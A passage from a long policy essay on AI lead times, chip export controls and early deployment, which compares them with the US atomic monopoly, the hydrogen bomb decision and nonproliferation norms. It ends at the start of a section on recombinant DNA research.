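| Chinese models, behind American ones | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei, in StanislavKrym |
| Leading American companies, behind one another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, in StanislavKrym |

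The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was about three months behind by Raschka's measure, although Wang puts Chinese developers six to nine months behind. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. Developers can tune a model for benchmarks whose questions are public, and the gap is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks. Raschka also counts only publicly available models. He notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so his figures are closer to a minimum.

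A single figure also goes out of date quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until one does, so people can get a smaller or larger figure by choosing when to measure it.

The gap shows little sign of a trend either. Epoch AI previously put the average at three months for an earlier set of models. Among the releases Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon Ergo was 175 in December 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1, but Raschka's figures do not show this.

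So only a few developers are at the front, but many more are a few months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and described the open-model market as having far more. These measures also average over many abilities, and a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, may spread earlier or later than the average suggests.

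If other developers are speeding up as METR found Anthropic was, a four-month gap also contains more change than it used to, but a hospital still takes as long to replace its old software.

### Preparing for the spread

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that defenders should plan for capabilities to spread. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

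Toner's objection depends on what a policy is trying to control. Some policies have a frontier target, such as knowing who is training the world's largest model. Training at the frontier always takes enormous clusters of chips, so the number of places to watch stays small. Other policies have a fixed-capability target, such as preventing novices from engineering smallpox. The access effect works against these policies, because the same capability needs less hardware every year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

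She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the time when people know that a dangerous capability will soon be widely available and can prepare for it. Against cyberattacks, they could help operators of power and water systems rework their security, and build the newest models into defensive software. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

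The buffer can begin with a clear forecast, before a working model exists, and Toner thought there was already such a forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens. Better forecasting therefore makes the buffer start earlier, and modest delays in open release make it end later. This weakens the case for early deployment, because a developer can sometimes give society more warning by testing a model it already has, without building a more dangerous one sooner.

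The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and could make society more fragile, because if a few companies hold all the powerful models, a security failure at one of them can affect everybody. This conflicts with the premise that fewer actors means less risk. They would put more of the defence where attacks arrive, such as in the filters that catch fraudulent emails.

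The difficulty for both arguments is time. By the measures above, open models trail closed ones by between three and ten months. That may be long enough to patch popular software, but it is much too short to develop a universal flu vaccine or replace old equipment in thousands of water plants. Even a clear forecast may not help, because governments often wait for a demonstration before they act.

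Some attacks may also be easier to carry out than to stop. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use leading models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but warn that biotechnology may strongly favour the attacker. One of Toner's readers added that defending against older models with newer ones also takes preparation, because someone has to put the newer models to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which should limit how quickly society changes, but criminals can use it without waiting for an organisation to approve the purchase.

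Toner concedes much of this. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she accepts that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is less hopeful about adapting to a loss of control, because humanity has experience adapting to dangerous tools but none controlling machines more capable than itself.

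The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Toner accepts limited efforts to slow the spread. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time. But that delay would be several times the average gap in 2026, so it would require much stronger measures than the current practice of releasing open models a little late.

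### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Toner thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping somebody with eight processors in a basement. She thinks they can more realistically limit who can build the clusters that frontier models need, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The United States has tried to slow China with such controls since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

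Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker chips that complied with the limits. The department restricted those chips too a year later, in October 2023, and Nvidia then produced a still weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024, the department restricted more chipmaking tools, as well as high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips.

The policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively stopped sales of the H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department set up a case-by-case review for such sales in January 2026.

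Tarun Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, complained to a Senate committee that even the earlier controls had come too slowly. Speed matters because chips keep working for years after export. If a rule comes a year late, a rival can buy chips for that extra year. Those chips gradually become outdated, but they may still be useful when the controls are supposed to matter most.

By late 2026, supporters of stricter controls had turned to Congress. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* describes three bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict advanced chips from reaching foreign competitors, the Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act would stop China from getting chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. Amodei was still asking for all three at the end of November,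 according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists a fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips.

### Why the date of powerful AI matters

Export controls should be most effective if powerful AI comes soon. A country that cannot buy advanced chips can learn to make them, but it needs years to develop the machines, build the factories and reach high volumes. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Chinese developers will have to train their models on whatever chips they can make, buy, smuggle or rent by then. If it arrives in 2035, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and the controls will have helped that industry by guaranteeing customers for its chips.

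The evidence for the short-term effect is fairly strong. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's main chip company, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei also makes fewer chips, which widens the gap in total computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power would equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies also name the shortage of chips as a main constraint.

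Both Feith and Anthropic favour tighter controls, and Anthropic competes with the companies the controls restrain. Their figures compare what manufacturers can produce, which differs from what developers can use. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. That ratio is much smaller than Huawei's output alone would suggest, presumably because Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

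The evidence on domestic chipmaking is harder to interpret. Anthropic sees little sign that Chinese efforts will challenge the American lead, and points out that Beijing began major industrial programmes such as Made in China 2025 years before the controls. It also quotes a Chinese executive who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. This shows that China wanted its own chips in any case, but the controls may still have made a difference, since a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to accept an inferior Huawei chip. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* makes a commercial version of this point against a related proposal, arguing that rules about whom American chipmakers must serve first would help their foreign competitors.

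Poor results up to 2027 are also weak evidence about the 2030s, because a policy can look like a complete success for several years and still fail within ten. Suppose Huawei's output does fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, and then doubles every year relative to Nvidia's. It would reach 16 percent in 2030 and 64 percent in 2032. Nobody knows whether growth like that is possible without the most advanced manufacturing equipment, which China cannot buy.

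If the American advantage is temporary, supporters of early deployment have another reason to hurry, since they would want powerful AI to arrive while the advantage lasts. Altman similarly wanted a short timeline while there were few labs. Anthropic wrote in its paper that 2026 may look in hindsight like "the breakaway opportunity for American AI". But export controls also reduce the need to hurry, because a developer whose rival is held back can take longer over each model without being overtaken.

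### Why the lead is shorter than the chip gap

Under the simple cost model, if the compute needed for a capability halves every six months, a country with a seventh of the compute should be about 17 months behind. Most published estimates of the Chinese lag are half that or less. The comparison is crude, because a country's total compute differs from the compute one company puts into one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers are getting some of their progress by other means.

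Anthropic blames two causes, the first of which is Chinese labs' access to American chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use.

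The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities at a fraction of the cost. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was still warning in July 2026 that rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way. Anthropic gives less weight to a third explanation, that Chinese researchers are good at making do with less. It acknowledges their talent but argues that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

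Distillation complicates the argument for early deployment, because a follower that relies on copying a better model can't start until that model is on sale. The sooner the leader releases it to the public, the sooner the follower catches up. Keeping a model inside the company, or giving it only to vetted users, should lengthen the window even if the number of chips stays the same.

Anthropic cites a study that projects a compute advantage of about 11 to 1 if the United States strengthens its restrictions. In the simple model, going from 7 to 1 to 11 to 1 would add only about four months to the lead. Stopping the copying might add more, if copying accounts for most of the difference between the model's 17 months and the six to nine that Wang estimates.

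### Controls on the models themselves

Companies and governments have begun to restrict the models as well. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies are located, as Chhabra told the Senate.

The government went further on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The department lifted the controls on the models, Mythos and Fable, after Anthropic added more safeguards (Zimmermann, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, 2026).

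Chip controls slow a rival's next model and take years to have their full effect. An order like this one works immediately, and while it lasts nobody can distil the withdrawn model through its public service. But it can also take the model away from people who would use it for defence, and it applies only to companies that answer to the American government. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Anthropic's models returned. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the public frontier when its weights were released, and an export order can't withdraw a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

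The order therefore made the field smaller for 19 days by removing one of its leaders. That could be justified if the models were unsafe, but it is the opposite of what chip controls are meant to do. It also means a developer that deploys early in the United States can no longer assume that it alone will decide who can use its models.

### What the lead is for

A government can use the extra months that export controls provide to move further ahead, or it can let its developers spend them on safety. In the second case, the developers arrive later with better models, and the rival is no closer than it would otherwise have been. Each month can serve only one of these purposes, but public arguments for a lead often appeal to both.

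Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, is the fullest statement by a leading developer of what the lead should achieve. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, policymakers have closed the gaps in export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American lab makes a large advance, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for the technology and strengthen their computer networks. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing uses AI for repression at home and cyberattacks abroad.

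The paper also gives a safety reason. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies on both sides will feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese labs are careful enough. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In one government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

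But most of the paper is about extending the lead. It recommends that the government speed up AI adoption and promote American exports, and in the future it favors, the lead is still growing in 2028. It does not specify how many of the 12 to 24 months developers should use for slower, more careful work. A lead gives a company time to be careful, but a company that is two years ahead and has no obligation to slow down can keep going at the same pace.

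The paper also says that talks with China on safety are most promising when the American advantage is large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the two countries could plan a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios. But a large American lead could also make talks less promising, because a country that expects to fall further behind may see a safety agreement as a way to keep it behind.

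It is also uncertain how hard China is trying to win this race. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Beijing wants AI as a practical tool for industry and public services and is not aiming for AGI. Anthropic replies, in effect, that Chinese labs are trying to build frontier AI whatever the official plan is. If Chan is right, the claim that somebody else will soon build the most dangerous systems anyway depends more on American companies than on Chinese ones.

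By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was putting more weight on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thought companies could work together to gain this time without giving up the American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wanted to restrict chip exports, and admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

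That November Anthropic also announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is usually at least a ninth of it. A reader of the announcement wondered whether the company had finished one stage of training and would have used the time for the next stage anyway. Outsiders could not easily check this.

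The same six weeks is a much larger part of Anthropic's lead over other American companies, if it has one. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, the delay uses up almost half the lead. Export controls don't slow that competitor, which buys the same chips from the same suppliers. Even if the controls gave the United States a two-year lead over China, a single company could spend only a few months of it on safety before an American rival passed it, unless its rivals slowed down too.

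## What did the United States gain from its atomic monopoly?

No AI developer has had a lead as clear as the one the United States had in atomic weapons in 1945. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Many American scientists and some officials hoped to use this time to put atomic weapons under international control. Their attempt is probably the closest historical test of the premise that early holders of a capability can set norms for later ones.

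### Hiroshima as a lesson

James Conant, the president of Harvard, helped run the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, and advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson to use the bomb against Japan. Jennet Conant, his granddaughter and biographer, writes in *From Triumph to Terror* that he mainly argued that the bomb's strength had to be proved to the world so that governments would see that war had become too destructive. But he and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, had earlier urged Stimson to demonstrate the first bomb to the Japanese before using it on them, according to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report.

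The physicist Edward Teller came to a similar view, but he had no faith in agreements at all, while Conant expected the shock to help governments agree on controls. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) refused his colleague Leo Szilard's request for support in opposing immediate military use. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because countries in a real conflict would use whatever was most decisive. He thought people could survive only by getting rid of war, and that they would not try until they knew the facts. "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing," he wrote.

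Four leading physicists who advised Stimson's committee also leaned towards using the bomb. Their June report, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), described a split among their fellow scientists. Some wanted a technical demonstration, and others thought that military use would save American lives and improve international prospects. The four felt closer to the second group and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But they also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking them for suggestions on how to cooperate. President Truman told Stalin in July only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, and did not ask for suggestions.

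The educational argument was at most an extra reason for the bombing. The main purpose was to end the war, and Stimson's committee had assumed from the start that the military would use the bomb. In a farewell speech published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled the belief that atomic weapons had a better chance of leading to a reasonable solution in the United States than anywhere else. He thought this was true, but said the real reason for the work was that scientists cannot stop themselves from finding out how the world works.

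### The case against surprise

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise use of the bomb would backfire. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that it would be very hard to persuade other countries to trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it, and international control depended on that trust. The report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, after which the United States could offer to give up the weapon if others did too.

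They also argued that even if control was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the race as long as possible. That meant avoiding even a demonstration. Other countries would then enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that a bomb could work. Meanwhile, American scientists were about to begin a stage of production that could supply a large stockpile in five or six years.

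This is a strong objection to early deployment, since it applies even if the first holder cares only about its lead. But Franck and colleagues saw difficulties with it. Without a demonstration, the public might not pay for further work, and enough information might leak to start the race anyway. Other countries might also distrust a programme that continued in secret.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the attempts to control the bomb, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that its use led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project and Britain to restart one. Stalin already knew about the American programme from spies, but Hiroshima proved that the design worked and made a Soviet bomb more urgent.

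The Chicago scientists seem to have misjudged the American public. They noted that Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan even to shorten the war, and doubted that an informed public would support atomic bombing. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing, according to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb*, while half of those in the same poll still opposed using gas. Approval fell by about half over the next two years, as people learned about the civilian deaths and radiation sickness. So the public learned some of what Conant had hoped the bombing would teach, but much of the change in opinion came too late to help the 1946 negotiations.

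In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on control before the bomb was ready. An approach at that stage might have looked like an offer rather than a threat. Bohr called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security, but he gave no details of how to verify an agreement. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea that September and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

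Nobody can say whether openness would have worked. In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) consider whether a demonstration and an offer of control, with no attack on Japan, could have prevented the arms race. Given Stalin's paranoia, they answer "perhaps not".

### From monopoly to rules

In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the technology. The State Department formed its own committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its technical advisers, led by Oppenheimer, wrote the most detailed plan of the period.

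Oppenheimer's group believed that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess the country's intentions. The group proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant with military uses. A country that opened its own mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to want the ore for.

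Countries could still do research and run power stations under licence, using material that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make bombs from it. This isn't technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. The authority would also do its own weapons research, because it could recognise new threats only if it stayed at the front of the field.

The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would notice and would still have plants of their own. The plan's safety therefore came mostly from early warning, since no country could prepare a surprise atomic attack with plants it did not control.

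The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in phases once the authority existed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that this would remove nearly all the American advantage within a period of years, because no nation would own atomic weapons or the means to make them. In its foreword to the published *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee also warned that the plan required the United States to disclose information that was not generally known.

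Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority but made several changes. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage.

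A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the dangerous plants | The international authority owns them | The international authority owns or manages them | National governments, under a treaty banning atomic weapons |
| What happens to violators | Other countries get early warning and can respond | International punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws; the veto stays |
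| What happens to American bombs | Phased handover once the authority exists | The United States keeps them until late in the process | Destruction within three months |

In December 1946, the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, since the plan could not work without Soviet participation. Talks continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

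### Why the American offer was hard to believe

Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to make concessions it could never reverse, such as revealing where its mines and laboratories were, which would show American planners what to bomb. The United States would make its main concession last, so it could stop at any earlier point and keep both its weapons and what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

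At the last stage, the Soviet Union would have had little power to make the United States disarm. Abolishing the veto would not have helped much, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and only the United States had atomic bombs. Even after complete disarmament, American engineers would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet engineers might not have, so the United States would probably have rearmed first if the agreement later collapsed. Soviet leaders therefore had a reason to finish their own bomb before signing anything.

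The order of steps Gromyko proposed gave the Americans a similar problem. They would have to destroy their weapons within three months, while the Soviet Union could keep building one in secret. Nobody then had satellites or any other way to check a closed country from outside.

A better sequence might have reduced the mistrust. In November 1945, Bush had proposed starting with a free exchange of basic science, then gradually introducing inspections as countries shared more practical knowledge. The opening steps would have required much less of the Soviet Union than Baruch's survey. But the United States would still have kept its bombs until the end, so Bush had not solved the problem of the last stage either.

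Both governments were also less sincere than their speeches suggested. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope and continued the talks mainly for propaganda. The Soviet government did much the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that no first holder could trade its lead for rules. But it does show that an offer to give up a monopoly later, on the holder's own schedule, may not persuade the country that has to act first.

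### How long the monopoly lasted

American officials disagreed widely about how much time they had.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years to overcome the American head start, 8–10 to draw even |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years |

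The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years and six weeks after the first American test. The scientists' estimates of how long this would take were close, but the estimate from the man with the most secret information was off by a factor of five.

Groves relied heavily on a plan to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of world output. He treated the plan as a state secret, so his critics could not examine it, and he won arguments by pointing out how little they knew. The Franck group had no access to his figures but noted that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land probably had uranium somewhere. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that uranium turned out to be much more common than people had thought.

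Many officials also believed that the Soviet Union was too poor and too damaged by the war to build a bomb soon. But a rough calculation by Carl Shulman, which Zaidi and Dafoe report, suggests that a project like the Manhattan Project would have cost about 7 percent of the Soviet Union's 1946 output, spread over several years. Spies made the work easier, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design used at Nagasaki.

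The mistaken forecast led to surprise in 1949, but it had already affected how the United States bargained. In early 1946 Truman believed the monopoly would last a long time, a belief he got directly from Groves. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. A first holder has most reason to bargain when it expects to lose its lead soon, so if it overestimates how long the lead will last, it may miss its chance to bargain.

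The United States spent most of its atomic monopoly building more bombs. According to declassified government figures, it had 9 weapons in 1946 and 170 in 1949. When Baruch addressed the UN, complete American disarmament would have meant giving up fewer than a dozen bombs. By 1959 the country had more than 10,000 warheads.

The monopoly also brought less diplomatic power than some officials had expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes came to support international control in late 1945 partly because he found that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviets. In 1948 the Soviet Union, which still had no atomic weapons, blockaded West Berlin. American bombs may have discouraged a larger attack in Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

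### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but the United States soon faced the same choice with a more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one, and Teller was among those who wanted an all-out effort to find out.

In October 1949, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed the effort, but they split over how to treat the Soviet Union. Six signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never build the weapon. They thought the country could set an example by holding back, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Conant, who in 1945 had wanted the world to see an atomic bomb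 used, was one of the six.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted American restraint to depend on what others did. They proposed that the United States invite other nations to pledge with it not to develop the bomb. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test its weapon and others could probably detect the explosion. If a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

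This proposal avoided much of what had made the Baruch Plan hard to accept. It required neither country to open its territory or give up existing weapons, and each could resume work if the other broke the pledge. But it would not have stopped laboratory research, so a government could still have prepared for a sudden test.

Truman announced on January 31, 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. His government never asked Moscow to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. His advisers had told him that the Soviet Union could build it too, and he did not want the Soviets to have it first.

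The idea returned in 1952, after American scientists had found a workable design. A panel of State Department consultants, again chaired by Oppenheimer, suggested postponing the first test and seeking an agreement that neither side would test. Bush, a panel member, was one of the strongest supporters of delay. The test was due a few days before a presidential election, and he thought the next president should make such an important decision. The panel feared that a successful test would make an agreement much harder to reach. Waiting would have carried limited risk, because the Americans had a device almost ready and could have answered a Soviet test fairly quickly.

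The administration went ahead with the test, and the device exploded on November 1, 1952 with a force of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts.

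It's unclear whether restraint would have lasted. Soviet scientists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness. This makes unilateral restraint in 1950 seem unpromising, but it is weaker evidence against a test ban, which would have given the United States a clear signal if the Soviets went ahead. Stalin also died in March 1953, so after a delay of a few months, different leaders could have considered the offer. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, came to see 1952 as a missed chance.

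### The norms that came later

Nuclear weapons have spread less since then than many people expected. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and then gave them up.

Kennedy's forecast was a warning, so the difference between the 25 nuclear powers he feared and the 9 that exist probably exaggerates how much later policies achieved. Some of the countries he had in mind could have built a bomb but may never have wanted to. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made it harder to start a secret programme, and American promises of protection gave several allies less reason to want a bomb.

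The monopoly did little to bring about these agreements. Governments agreed on the first test ban when four countries had nuclear weapons, and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, when five did. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. The Baruch Plan would have required the strongest country to give up its advantage, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly kept weaker countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

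Early attempts to share the technology safely sometimes increased the danger. From 1953 the United States offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build weapons. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful help and later built bombs. Existing arsenals also kept growing, and countries eventually made well over 50,000 weapons.

The strongest norm is against using nuclear weapons at all. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, the economist Thomas Schelling said the most spectacular event of the previous half century was one that had not happened. He thought the norm grew stronger each time a government fought a war without using its bombs, because leaders came to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from all others. The distinction had to be simple, since a rule that allowed small nuclear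 weapons would leave no obvious place to stop.

The United States often resisted this norm. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a policy that nuclear weapons were as available for use as other munitions, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to break down the distinction between them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that much of the pressure for the norm came from others, including protest movements and countries without the bomb. American presidents gradually found the political and moral consequences of using the bomb too serious, even against enemies who could not strike back with nuclear weapons, so deterrence can't fully explain their restraint.

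It is harder to tell how much Hiroshima contributed to the taboo. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that the taboo would have been as strong if nobody had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The history of poison gas supports their view. Governments had largely ignored an 1899 ban on gas projectiles, but after the horrors of the First World War they agreed on a much more effective ban in 1925. Conant and Teller may therefore have been right that people needed to see the weapon used. But governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, though these had much less military value.

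Hiroshima could also have had the opposite effect. The historian Andrew Rotter writes that scientists on the project worried that combat use would set a bad precedent. If the United States had used atomic bombs again in Korea, people might now remember Hiroshima as the start of a practice. The lesson people drew from Hiroshima depended on decades of restraint that nobody could have promised in 1945. The atomic bombings also killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year, according to the usual estimates, so they are a poor model for making a technology safer by using it early.

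### Scarce materials and visible tests

AI lacks some of the features that made nuclear weapons controllable. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and easy to keep from others. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but they are harder to control, as American restrictions on sales to China have shown. Anyone can also copy a trained model, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without the material.

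Atomic weapons and AI also gain value differently. Even one crude atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, but once a country can survive an attack and strike back, more bombs add little. AI becomes more useful gradually, and nobody has found a point where further improvement stops mattering. A leading AI developer therefore has less reason to decide it has enough. AI already earns money across the economy, so a plan to put all the dangerous work under international ownership would meet far more commercial resistance than Acheson and Lilienthal faced.

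AI development has no equivalent of visible nuclear tests, and this may be the greater loss, because the most practical proposals for nuclear restraint, including Fermi and Rabi's pledge and the 1963 test ban, relied on detecting tests. The ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to tell from earthquakes. An American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test within a week by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific. Progress inside an AI company leaves no such trace, and METR could measure Anthropic's progress only because the company gave it access.

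## What did biologists do while few laboratories could do the dangerous work?

A dangerous experiment in biology can fit on a laboratory bench, so outsiders are even less likely to detect it than a bomb test. Control has depended mostly on what researchers agree to do and what public agencies agree to fund. In 1974 the first scientists able to splice genes paused, then went ahead with precautions. In 2011 two influenza laboratories created a dangerous virus to prepare for it. In 2024 some of the people best placed to build "mirror" bacteria asked that nobody build them.

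### Recombinant DNA: a pause, then precautions

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called him to object. The hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether the hybrid could give people cancer. Berg consulted other scientists and put off moving the hybrid into bacteria.

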